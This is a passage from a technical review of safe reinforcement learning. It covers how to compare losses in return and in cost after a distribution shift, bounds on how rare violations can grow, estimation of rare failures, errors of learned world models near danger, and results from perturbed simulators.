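An operator may care less about the size of a change than about how much of the tolerance it used up. Let *J*<sub>pass</sub> be the lowest acceptable return and *C*<sub>stop</sub> the highest acceptable cost. The shares of the two margins that a shift consumes are

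$$m_J=\frac{J_0-J_1}{J_0-J_{\text{pass}}}, \qquad m_C=\frac{C_1-C_0}{C_{\text{stop}}-C_0}.$$

A value above 1 means failure. Both shares are plain numbers and mean the same thing, which makes this the most natural common scale.

If the pass mark for Doggo among people is a return of 700 and the highest acceptable cost is 10, the transferred robot has used 19/265 (7 per cent) of its margin in return and 1.7/7.8 (22 per cent) of its margin in cost, so safety has suffered more. Raising the pass mark to 900 increases the share for return to 19/65 (29 per cent), which means competence has suffered more. The result changes at a pass mark of about 878, and nothing in the experiment justifies choosing a pass mark above or below that.

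The scale also fails when the robot starts at the limit, as it tends to after constrained training, because the margin is then zero and any increase in cost is an infinite share of it. Operators can avoid this by setting the training budget below the level at which they would withdraw the robot. For example, they might train for 0.2 contacts per delivery and withdraw it only at 0.5.

For the hallway robots, the scales give the following answers to the question of which declined more, competence or safety.

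| Scale | Point, poles | Point, people | Doggo, poles | Doggo, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage change | Safety | Competence | Safety | Safety |
| Pass or fail, limits 700 and 10 | Safety | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Pass or fail, limits 700 and 3 | Safety | Neither | Safety | Safety |
| Penalized return, weight 1 | Safety | Competence | Neither | Competence |
| Share of margin, limits 700 and 10 | Safety | Undefined | Safety | Safety |
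| Share of margin, limits 900 and 10 | Safety | Undefined | Undefined | Competence |

Point among poles is the only case where every scale gives the same answer, and that answer depends on counting every step of contact. The direction of each change, however, doesn't depend on the scale. Compared with robots trained on site, the transferred robots were worse on both measures in two cases, less competent but safer in one, and more competent but less safe in one.

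### What a study should report

A count of breaches and failures is enough to support the modest claim that agents breach budgets more often than they fail tasks, if the researchers fix both limits before they see the results and repeat the count with tighter and looser limits. The share of margin and the log-odds are the most defensible scales for the claim that safety declines more than task competence. The share of margin suits an operator with real tolerances for both return and cost. Log-odds suit a researcher who wants to compare a skill and a safety record that were equally reliable before the shift. Neither percentage changes in cost nor differences between normalized return and normalized cost support either claim.

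Whatever the scale, readers need the raw return and cost, the budget, the episode length and the exact event that incurs a cost, so that they can recalculate the result. They also need the same agent's results in the nominal environment, to see how much its performance fell after the shift, and the results of an agent trained in the new environment, to see how much of that drop was avoidable. Some of it may not be, since a wet floor may cause more contacts even for a robot trained on one.

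Researchers should report averages alongside the share of episodes in each of the four outcomes, from competent and safe to incompetent and unsafe. Otherwise, a few stuck robots can raise the average cost enough to look like a general loss of caution. If the agent continues to learn after the shift, researchers can also use measures that *CSPO* (2026) applies to training: how often the agent exceeds its cost budget, how long it takes to get back under it, and how much return it keeps while it recovers.

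Finally, the study needs enough training runs. *CRAX* trained each method up to 20 times from different random starting points. The margin of error on a final score averaged about 90 per cent of the score with two runs, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, three runs gave a narrower margin than 20 because the first few happened to agree. A comparison of lost return with added cost combines the errors of at least four such scores, so a study with three runs could easily be wrong about which is larger.

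## Whether rare violations react more strongly than average reward to small changes

Some safety limits concern events that almost never happen. If a delivery robot hits something in one in 10,000 deliveries, a slight change in its surroundings can make collisions eight times as common while its average reward barely changes. This follows from probability theory and holds for any rare event, harmful or not.

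### Two bounds for one shift

A trajectory is the complete record of one episode. Let *P* be the probability distribution of trajectories in the nominal environment and *Q* the distribution after a shift, with the same policy in both. Relative entropy measures how far *Q* is from *P*:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\tau)}{P(\tau)}\right].$$

Relative entropy is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical, and it grows as *Q* favours trajectories that were unlikely under *P*. A value of 0.001 is small. If the shift changes only the average of one normally distributed quantity, such as where the robot stops at the loading dock, it means that the average has moved by about 4.5 per cent of a standard deviation.

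Now rescale return so that the worst possible episode counts as 0 and the best as 1. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in its mean:

$$|J_Q-J_P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,P)}=\sqrt{0.0005}\approx 0.022.$$

A robot that averages 84 points out of a possible 100 can therefore lose at most about 2.2 of them.

The same inequality covers the probability of a violation, but it is nearly useless for a rare one, since it would let a probability of 0.0001 rise to 0.0225. A sharper bound comes from Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, a paper about choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. Their central inequality rests on a general fact about relative entropy. For an event with probability *p* before the shift and *q* after it, that fact gives

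$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D(Q\,\|\,P).$$

The left side is the relative entropy between two biased coin flips. It can't exceed the relative entropy between the distributions over full trajectories, because reducing a trajectory to "violation" or "no violation" only discards information.

If *p* = 0.0001 and the relative entropy is limited to 0.001, then *q* = 0.0008 gives a first term of 0.0008 × ln 8, or about 0.00166, and a second term of about −0.00070. Their sum is about 0.00096, just inside the limit. The largest *q* allowed is about 0.00082, so the violation can become roughly eight times as likely. The next table repeats the calculation for other starting probabilities with the same limit.

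| Probability before | Highest probability after | Factor | Absolute rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.522 | 1.04 | 0.022 |
| 0.1 | 0.114 | 1.14 | 0.014 |
| 0.01 | 0.0148 | 1.5 | 0.0048 |
| 0.001 | 0.0027 | 2.7 | 0.0017 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00082 | 8.2 | 0.0007 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00038 | 38 | 0.0004 |

The factor grows as the event becomes rarer, while the absolute rise shrinks. For an event with a probability of one in a billion, the factor is about 95,000, which would raise the probability to roughly one in 10,000. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) shows that for quantities whose extremes follow a power law, the worst-case probability of exceeding a level *x* falls only in proportion to 1/ln *x*. Making an event much rarer in the nominal environment therefore adds little protection against the worst shift.

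The order of the two distributions matters as well. If *D*(*P*‖*Q*) is 0.001 instead of *D*(*Q*‖*P*), the probability of 0.0001 can rise nearly fourteenfold.

### What the worst case would take

A shift reaches the bound only if it multiplies the probability of every violating trajectory by the same factor, about eight, and takes the difference evenly from all the others. A floor that became slippery only where the robot passes close to a shelf might come near this. Such a shift moves 0.0007 of the total probability, so it can't change mean return by more than 0.0007. A shift that lowers return by the full 0.022 has to use its relative entropy to change the probabilities of ordinary deliveries, and may leave the probability of contact unchanged. No single shift of this size reaches both limits.

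Most physical changes are less selective. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, consider a model with adjustable parameters, such as the friction of a floor, and ask how fast the logarithm of an event's probability changes as one of them moves. A standard bound on this sensitivity grows as 1/√*p*, which makes it about 100 times a baseline value when *p* is 0.0001. They call that bound "rather useless", because they expect the true sensitivity of a rare event to be of ordinary size. Their own bound is

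$$\min_{\alpha>0}\;\frac{H(\alpha)+\ln(1/p)}{\alpha},$$

where *H* describes how unevenly the parameter affects different trajectories. If those effects follow a normal distribution with variance *F*, then *H*(α) = *F*α²/2 and the minimum is

$$\sqrt{2F\ln(1/p)}.$$

With *F* = 1, this is 4.3 for a probability of one in 10,000 and 6.1 for a probability of one in 100 million. Extremely rare events therefore react more strongly than rare ones to a smooth change of this kind, but only modestly.

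Both calculations also assume someone knows the size of the shift. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a related family of distances to predict whether a drone swarm in flight will break its specification. They start from simulated flights and an assumed limit on the distance between simulator and reality. They acknowledge engineers often don't know this limit and have to treat it as a setting. If the new warehouse has people in it and the old one had none, the relative entropy is infinite and neither bound applies.

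### A wider spread around the same average

In a more ordinary example that doesn't assume a worst case, the robot passes a shelf with a clearance of 18.6 cm, and its sideways error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The clearance is 3.72 standard deviations, so the robot touches the shelf with probability 0.0001. Wheel wear then increases the standard deviation by 20 per cent, to 6 cm. The clearance is now only 3.1 standard deviations, and the probability of contact is about 0.001, ten times what it was.

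The robot's average position and route have not changed, and its mean return is practically the same. The contrast again arises because contacts are rare. If the clearance had been 5 cm, or one standard deviation, the same wear would have raised the probability of a contact only from 16 to 20 per cent.

This change has a relative entropy of about 0.038, far more than in the first example. Under the general bound, the worst shift of this size could raise contacts a hundredfold, to about 0.01. Worn wheels raise them about a tenth as much.

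The tenfold rise also depends on the errors being normally distributed, which makes large ones very rare. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a normal distribution described the extremes of an agent's costs poorly, and that a generalized Pareto distribution, which can have a much thicker tail, described them better. If the chance of an error larger than *x* falls as 1/*x*³, 20 per cent more spread multiplies the chance of a contact by 1.2³, or about 1.7, however rare the contact was. Thick-tailed errors require a wider clearance, but the contact rate then reacts less to a change in spread.

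Engineers who don't know the shape of the tail can use a guarantee that holds for every shape. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual estimates of a limit on violation probability become unstable as the permitted probability shrinks, and it replaces them with one based on Cantelli's inequality. With a clearance of *k* standard deviations, that inequality caps the probability of a contact at

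$$\frac{1}{1+k^2}.$$

Guaranteeing a violation probability of at most 0.0001 requires a *k* of about 100, which means five metres of clearance for the delivery robot. Wear that widened the spread by 20 per cent would weaken this guarantee only slightly, to 0.000144, but a robot that needs five metres of clearance could not use an ordinary aisle.

### Rare failures at the task

These derivations don't assume that the event is harmful. If the robot fails to complete one delivery in 10,000, the same small shift can make that failure eight times as likely. If it fails to complete 20 per cent of its deliveries and touches something in 20 per cent, the shift can raise each rate to at most about 22 per cent. Rarity alone can therefore explain an eightfold rise in contacts.

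An eightfold rise can also be small in absolute terms. In 10,000 deliveries, the operator would expect eight contacts instead of one. Whether to call this a large loss of safety depends on the scale used and, above all, on what the robot hits. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. For that company, an accident rate above one in 100 million miles makes the car worse than no car. A rise from 0.5 to 4 accidents per 100 million miles would exceed that limit without noticeably changing the car's average speed or punctuality.

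### Where violations are common

Many benchmarks for safe reinforcement learning are poorly suited to studying this effect. Violations are routine in Safety Gymnasium, for example, where the usual budget is 25 units of cost per 1,000-step episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports average costs between 19 and 87 per episode for five standard algorithms on three of the benchmark's navigation tasks.

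If an agent can incur at most one unit of cost per step, dividing its cost by 1,000 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sharper bound applies to its average. A relative entropy of 0.001 then allows an average cost of 25 to rise by 29 per cent, to about 32. This is still larger in proportion than the possible change in a typical return, but far below an eightfold rise. If cost does rise eightfold in such a benchmark after a change of floor, rarity is unlikely to be the reason, and a larger shift or a policy that has stopped working is a more likely explanation.

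Tetteh and Fleming also measured the less common, extremely costly episodes. They averaged the cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes, known as conditional value at risk, or CVaR. This average was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget for every combination of algorithm and task. One algorithm, CPO, had an average cost of 19, within the budget of 25, but its worst 10 per cent of episodes averaged 139.

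*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR, the average over the worst episodes, equals the ordinary average under the worst permitted shift in trajectory probabilities. For the worst tenth, a shift is permitted if it makes no trajectory more than ten times as likely. One of these shifts could therefore raise CPO's average cost from 19 to 139, while an agent whose average cost over the worst tenth is within budget would stay within budget under all of them. These shifts can be drastic. If only the worst tenth of episodes still occurs, the relative entropy is ln 10, or 2.3, more than 2,000 times the value in the first example.

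Training against the worst episodes had mixed results. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on a navigation task crowded with hazards, but return collapsed before the worst tenth of episodes came within budget. On two simulated running tasks with speed limits, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept a good return. The researchers think this is because safe running episodes were frequent and earned high returns, while safe navigation episodes were either rare or unproductive.

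### Why ordinary testing misses the change

Suppose an engineer wants to show that a robot's violation probability is below 0.0001. If the true value were exactly 0.0001, the chance of *n* clean episodes in a row would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, this has to be at most 0.05, so

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9999}\approx 29{,}956.$$

The engineer needs about 30,000 episodes without a single violation, and has to start again after a change of warehouse.

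A typical test is much shorter. If the contact rate has risen to 0.0008, a test of 1,000 deliveries has a 45 per cent chance of showing no contacts. The same test would measure mean return, on its scale from 0 to 1, to within about 0.03. A short test can therefore reveal a moderate loss of competence but miss an eightfold rise in contacts. This biases experiments with few episodes against the thesis, because they will often fail to detect a large increase in rare violations.

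Uesato and colleagues showed the problem in two simulations, one of a humanoid that had to stay standing and one of a car that had to avoid walls. After nearly 300,000 training episodes, a typical humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester who chose starting positions at random would have needed more episodes than the whole of training to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one fall.

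To find failures faster than random testing could, the researchers trained a network on the failures of earlier versions of the agent, which had failed more often. The network predicted which starting positions were dangerous, and the researchers tested the final agent on those with the highest predicted risk. In the median case, random testing needed 3,100 times as many episodes to find a failure for the humanoid and 198 times as many for the car. The method doesn't work if the final agent's weaknesses are unlike those of earlier versions.

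Searching for starting positions that lead to falls exaggerates how often falls happen. A second method corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives each fall less weight the more the search favoured its starting position. This method needed about 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 per cent confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

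Some of their other results show how easily a rare failure rate changes. Training the car on tracks with sharper turns cut its failures by a factor of roughly 20. Having it always take its most probable action, instead of sampling from its policy, cut them by about half. Among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training, reliability rose and fell from one to the next, whereas average return in reinforcement learning usually improves fairly steadily. Random testing could not reveal this, because 36 of the 50 versions never fell during the test. But the humanoid's task was to stay upright, so these results don't separate safety from competence.

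*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested agents in layouts they had never seen. In a gridworld, a small map of squares, standard agents performed almost perfectly on 1,000 training layouts but did not reliably avoid catastrophes in new ones. Two additions greatly reduced the catastrophes but did not eliminate them: combining the judgements of several networks, and using a separate classifier to block dangerous actions. Similar measures brought no such improvement in the video game CoinRun.

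These catastrophes need a different explanation from the eightfold rise. An unseen layout had zero probability in the training set, so the relative entropy is infinite and the bound does not limit the damage. The agents had learned what to avoid in 1,000 layouts without learning a rule that covered a new one. The practical lesson is similar, because a clean record in training was weak evidence of safety elsewhere.

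### Newer ways to estimate rare failures

Recent work on rare failures often concerns language models, which may be tested on a few thousand queries and then answer billions a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated the chance of a harmful answer for each query in a small test set, then extended the trend in the ten highest chances to a much larger number of queries. When 900 queries were used to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method can reveal failures that appear only because a model is used more. It assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, so a change in the kind of user would require a new test.

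Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied outputs as rare as one in a billion. They altered a model's weights until the rare output became common, sampled from the altered model, and used importance sampling to estimate the output's probability under the original model. In the setting easiest to verify, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for outputs rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate from a small model, GPT-2, the error stayed below about 1.2 orders of magnitude (a factor of 16) in 95 per cent of repetitions, averaged over outputs this rare.

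An estimate this coarse can rule out some disasters, but it can't detect an eightfold change. Even the humanoid estimates, each accurate to within a factor of three, could misstate the ratio between two environments by a factor of nine. Measuring how the rate of rare violations changes under distribution shift therefore requires more precise estimates, both before and after the shift, than judging whether an agent is safe enough in one environment.

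## Whether learned models are least accurate near unsafe states

Some agents plan ahead by learning a model of their surroundings from data and using it to predict the results of different actions. If these predictions were least accurate in situations close to harm, such an agent might keep doing its task well while misjudging dangers. There is some evidence that predictions are least accurate in these situations, but there is better evidence that an error of the same size does more damage there.

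### Planning with a learned model

Model-based safe reinforcement learning repeats five steps:

1. The agent acts and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. It fits a model that predicts the next state from the present state and action.
3. It imagines several plans by feeding each predicted state back into the model.
4. It adds up the predicted reward and cost of each plan.
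5. It chooses a plan, carries out the first action, observes the result and plans again.

*Guided Safe Shooting* (Paolo, Thomas and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple planner of this kind. At every step it draws 100 random sequences of ten actions, keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, and picks the one with the highest predicted return. In one test, reward increased with the height of a two-jointed pendulum's tip, but the highest positions were unsafe. The pendulum spent 24.8 per cent of its time in the unsafe region under a planner that ignored cost, and 1.1 per cent under the safe planner. The safe planner also earned less reward, averaging 1.35 per step instead of 2.07.

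An agent can also use imagined trajectories to train a policy, as Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, did. They point out that a state can be harmless in itself and still make harm unavoidable, like that of a car too close to a pedestrian to brake in time. The agent therefore has to look far enough ahead to avoid such states as well. If harm follows within *H*\* steps, and the agent then receives a penalty *C* at every later step, the best policy avoids these states whenever

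$$C>\frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}}-r_{\max},$$

where *r*<sub>min</sub> and *r*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest rewards per step and γ is the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty must exceed 0.11 if harm follows within 10 steps, and 1.73 if it can take 100. This result assumes that the agent knows exactly what its actions will do.

### The same error in return and in cost

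Suppose the delivery robot plans to drive 10 metres down an aisle, and its model predicts that it will clear a pallet by 3 cm. The model has underestimated how much the wheels slip, so by the time the robot reaches the pallet it is 5 cm closer than predicted. A sideways drift of 5 cm over 10 metres shortens the forward distance by about

$$\frac{0.05^2}{2\times 10}=0.000125\text{ metres},$$

or an eighth of a millimetre. The predicted progress is almost exactly right, but the predicted near miss is a collision.

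The 5 cm error in this example can cause harm even if it is no larger near the pallet than elsewhere. With a clearance of 30 cm, it would have been harmless. The same error could also make a robot fail its task if it had to push a parcel into a narrow slot.

Which errors matter therefore depends on the task. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added errors to the agent's model, sometimes in details the plan depended on and sometimes in irrelevant ones. The agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time with one model and 37 per cent with another, although the two models' total errors differed by only 1 per cent.

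The researchers then changed the task so that a colour showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a hazard. A model that often got the colour wrong had been harmless in the first task, where the agent succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In the second task, the success rate fell to 82 per cent, and the agent sometimes walked into the hazard. High average accuracy is therefore weak evidence of safety. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) calls instead for evidence that connects model errors to unsafe decisions.

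### Why errors might gather near danger

The scarcity of unsafe events in training data also affects learned models. If only 200 of a million recorded steps involve contact, a model that never predicts contact is still right about it in 99.98 per cent of steps. Ordinary training does little to correct the remaining errors.

Contacts, slips and falls are also abrupt. A robot that clears a shelf by 1 cm continues as before, while one that is 2 cm closer hits it and may stop or spin. A model that averages over the two cases may predict that the robot slows down slightly, which happens in neither case. Thomas and colleagues removed contact forces from the observations of two of their simulated robots because these forces were difficult to model.

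Errors can also grow along a predicted trajectory, because each prediction becomes the input for the next one. If every step adds 1 cm of error and increases the existing error by a fifth, the total is about 7 cm after five steps and 26 cm after ten. Shorter plans avoid much of this growth, but a robot that needs eight steps to brake must predict at least eight steps ahead.

Like an engineer who picks policies by their estimated cost, the planner tends to favour plans whose danger the model has missed. Suppose 20 of its 100 candidate plans are fast but end in a collision, and the model independently overlooks each collision with a probability of 5 per cent. The chance that at least one of the dangerous plans looks safe is

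$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64.$$

If the dangerous plans are all faster than the safe ones, the planner will choose a plan that leads to a collision in 64 per cent of its decisions, even though the model correctly classifies 95 per cent of the dangerous plans. Overestimated returns also lead the planner to choose poor plans, but these usually only delay the robot.

### What measurements of error show

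A direct test would compare a model's errors in dangerous and harmless states that are equally common in its training data and involve equally abrupt changes. The closest studies measure error where data are scarce or at particular events, so they test the reasons given for the claim more than the claim itself.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a large model to predict video in 200 simulated tasks. For four tasks, they mapped how often the training data covered each region and where the model's predicted images failed a consistency check. Failures clustered where training data were sparse, especially at the edge of the region the agents had visited. Unsafe states often lie at that edge, but so do harmless states that agents rarely visit. Fast motion also raised all three of their warning signals, which fits the argument about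 abrupt events.

Wang and colleagues trained one of their models on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent seldom picked up the key. The model's average squared error in predicting whether the agent was carrying the key was 0.070, but at the moment of pick-up it was 0.67, almost ten times as large. The planner therefore treated the goal as unreachable, and the agent never reached it. Because the pick-up was rare and abrupt but not dangerous, this loss of competence supports rarity and abruptness as explanations for large model errors. It gives no reason to think that safety is at a special disadvantage.

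In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tracked prediction error while robots were acting. In one simulation, the error rose sharply when a car entered a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as in training. In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The error jumped when the arm grasped the dustpan and the tomato bounced, and rose again near the end as the dustpan tilted. Only the tilt threatened to spill the tomato, but the researchers had also delayed the model's camera images in that run, which may explain much of the final rise.

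### Where a glucose shield stops predicting

The shield that Kwon and colleagues designed for simulated diabetes patients predicts blood glucose for up to two hours after each proposed action. Glucose below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) is too low, and the shield penalizes any action predicted to take glucose below 80. But when the patient's current glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield suspends these checks and relies on the policy. Below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and makes the patient eat carbohydrates.

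Kwon and colleagues suspended the checks in this zone because small amounts of noise made the shield overreact, for example by repeatedly recommending carbohydrates. The zone includes the 70 mg/dL limit, so the shield stops predicting where a prediction might seem most useful. The simulator provides some protection by rejecting insulin doses when the glucose sensor reads below 70.

This design choice does not show that the model is least accurate near unsafe states, because a model that is equally accurate everywhere would cause the same problem. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4.4 mg/dL, about the typical error that Kwon and colleagues measured. If an action would take glucose to a minimum of 82, the model would still predict a value below 80 about a third of the time. If the true minimum were 100, that would happen about three times in a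 million. The shield therefore gives many more false alarms near the limit, even though the model is no less accurate there. In these errors the shield flags safe actions as unsafe, which is also the opposite of what the argument predicts.

A more worrying weakness is that the 10 mg/dL safety margin is probably too small for many unseen patients. Kwon and colleagues set it at roughly twice the model's typical error, and they prove that the shield keeps glucose above 70 with high probability if the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than the margin. On unseen patients, however, the average error ranged from about 8 mg/dL for adults with type 2 diabetes to 30 for children with type 1. It exceeded the margin in five of the nine patient groups, although some of these errors are harmless underestimates.

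### When disagreement fails as a warning

An agent could compensate for a poor model if it could detect when the model's predictions are unreliable. A common method is to train several models on the same data and measure how much they disagree. The agent can then treat states with uncertain predictions as unsafe, or add a penalty to their predicted cost, as SPiDR does when randomized simulators disagree. Paolo and colleagues did neither, because their planner used a single model that didn't estimate its uncertainty. They warn that an inaccurate model could easily lead their agent into unsafe states.

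Disagreement between models can be low even when all of them are wrong. In the slippery-zone experiment, disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside, and it stayed below the alarm level until the car crashed. The models had learned the same normal speed, so they made the same mistake.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in models that compress camera images into a compact internal state. Imagined trajectories that started in unfamiliar states tended to drift back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell even as the predictions became less accurate. When the familiar states had high rewards, the models also overestimated the return. A model of a walking robot might thus turn an imagined stumble into a normal stride, hiding a fall and exaggerating the robot's progress.

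### Caution and lost competence

Agents can also be too cautious. Thomas and colleagues prove a safety guarantee for an agent that considers a set of possible next states and assumes the worst of them. The set must always contain the true next state, and an action counts as safe if its value in the worst case is at least

$$\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma},$$

the value of earning the lowest reward forever without an accident. In unfamiliar states, the set may have to be so large that no action passes this test.

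In their practical algorithm, the researchers averaged over the models instead of using the worst case. Averaging worked better, probably because the worst case was too conservative and discouraged exploration. The algorithm still matched or exceeded the return of methods without a model in four simulated movement tasks, with a fraction of their safety violations. Raising the penalty for violations reduced their number but made the agent take longer to learn the task.

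Cao and Bansal base caution on errors that the agent has already observed. At each step, their safety filter compares the predicted state with the one it infers from the camera. It uses recent errors to draw a region around the next prediction and judges the proposed action by the worst state in that region. A backup policy takes over if that state looks too dangerous. The filter aims for a chosen share α of errors to fall outside the region, and it adjusts a working value α<sub>t</sub> after every step:

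$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t).$$

Here err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the latest error fell outside the region (a miss) and 0 otherwise (a hit), and a lower α<sub>t</sub> makes the region larger. With their settings of α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by 0.04 and each hit raises it by 0.01, so one miss cancels four hits.

They compared this filter with three others on a simulated arm that had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the model's time step or delayed its images, a filter that treated disagreement as danger had the fewest failures, but it raised so many alarms that the robot often stalled. The new filter completed the task most often and had far fewer failures than the other two. With the car, by contrast, disagreement had failed to reveal a real danger.

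The researchers also tested the filters in 480 runs on a real arm. When the camera images were delayed, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing one. These runs replayed recorded movements, so they could not show whether a filter would make the robot stall. The new filter also becomes more cautious only after it detects an error, which may be too late if the first large error is the collision itself.

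### Practising failure

Engineers can collect more data on failures by letting agents fail in a simulator, where accidents do no real damage. Cao and Bansal trained their model of the vase task on 3,000 simulated runs, 1,286 of which were failures. This removes much of the data shortage, but it doesn't make a falling vase easier to predict. In one example, a filter without their correction still intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to save.

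Imperfect predictions can still help an agent recognize danger. *WAtcher* (2026) describes a safety monitor for robot arms that predicts the outcome of a proposed action. Using these predictions raised the monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe cases) from 75.6 to 81.0 per cent on one test set and from 72.1 to 77.4 per cent on another. The predictions must therefore have been of some use near danger.

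Planning can be very safe when the model is accurate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control*, Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues (2021) gave their planner the exact equations of a simplified simulated drone and required it to keep the drone within a region slightly smaller than the safe one. The drone did not leave the safe region once in a million training steps.

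Practice in a simulator helps only if the simulated dangers resemble those the system will face in use. The model of the car had learned from 1,500 runs on a floor without a slippery zone. It could learn from collisions at the normal speed, but it could not learn from them how much earlier the car would need to turn at 1.5 times that speed.

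## What happens to return and cost when simulators are changed

In a simulator, researchers can train a policy, freeze it, change one number such as the length of a leg, and measure return and cost again. This is the most direct way to see whether safety or competence fails first. In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues knew of no earlier study of how such a change affects an agent's ability to meet its constraints.

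### Longer limbs and heavier poles

Researchers trained policies for ten tasks on three simulated machines: a cart that balances a pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The cart had to keep the pole moving slowly whenever it was nearly upright. The walker had to limit the speed of its joints, and the four-legged robot had to limit its joint angles. In every task, the policy learned to do the job and keep its expected cost within the limit. The researchers then changed the damping, masses or limb lengths without retraining the policy. As the changes grew, return fell and cost exceeded the limit by more on all three machines.

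They also trained several versions of two standard algorithms, D4PG and DMPO, to test whether making return robust also makes the constraint robust, or vice versa. The agent always acted on the unaltered machine, but at every step the simulator also computed where the same action would have led on altered machines. An agent with robust return learned from the lowest predicted return, and an agent with a robust constraint learned from the highest predicted cost. The table gives averages over six tasks, on alterations that no agent had trained with. Return can reach 1,000 per episode, and overshoot is the excess cost per step.

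| Training | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constraint | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Robust return only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Robust constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both robust | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Training for robust return alone left the overshoot almost unchanged, while training for a robust constraint cut it by about two fifths. If both measures depended on a single skill, such as balance, training for robust return should have reduced the overshoot too. Competence and safety can therefore generalize separately on these machines, as the thesis requires. The thesis also requires safety to generalize less reliably than competence, but the table can't establish this because the differences in return are little larger than their margins of error, which range from 57 to 93 points.

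Mankowitz and colleagues do not tabulate the average return on the unaltered simulators, so the two losses cannot be compared directly. Since return cannot exceed 1,000, the ordinary D4PG policies lost at most 327 points. They had learned to meet their cost limits before the change, so nearly all of the overshoot is probably new. The overshoot of 0.18 is larger than the cost limit itself in five of the six tasks, where that limit was 0.1 or 0.115. The researchers count each unit of overshoot as 1,000 points of return, so this overshoot equals about 182 points. Competence therefore suffered more than safety if the original return averaged above 855, and less if it was lower.

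These policies are hard to sort into the four outcomes for the same reason. They are unsafe on average, but a D4PG policy with a return of 673 is competent if the pass mark is 600 but not if it is 700.

The averages also mix mild alterations with drastic ones. The poles were up to eight times as heavy as the original, and the four-legged robot's shins were nearly five times as long. A policy would be expected to fail at both the task and the safety constraint after changes that large. A small alteration that made the policy break only the speed limit would be more informative, but averaging would hide that result.

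Some agents stayed safe when the simulator changed. Walker agents trained for a robust constraint stayed well within the limit on both the original body and one with a different thigh length. The researchers suggest that these agents may even have been too cautious. However, they had the advantage of training with other thigh lengths, which requires an engineer to know in advance what is likely to change.

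### New patients

In the diabetes experiments, Kwon and colleagues trained each policy on one simulated patient and tested it on nine others. For each algorithm, they trained nine policies, one for each combination of three age groups and three forms of treatment. Each age group had its own training patient.

They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a clinical risk index. At a glucose level *G*, the index is

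$$10\,\big[1.509\,\big((\ln G)^{1.084}-5.381\big)\big]^2,$$

averaged over time. It is zero at about 112 mg/dL, close to 8 at both 70 and 180, about 18 at 54 and about 22 at 250. A fall of 42 from the ideal level therefore counts roughly as much as a rise of 68, because low glucose is the more urgent danger.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
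|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
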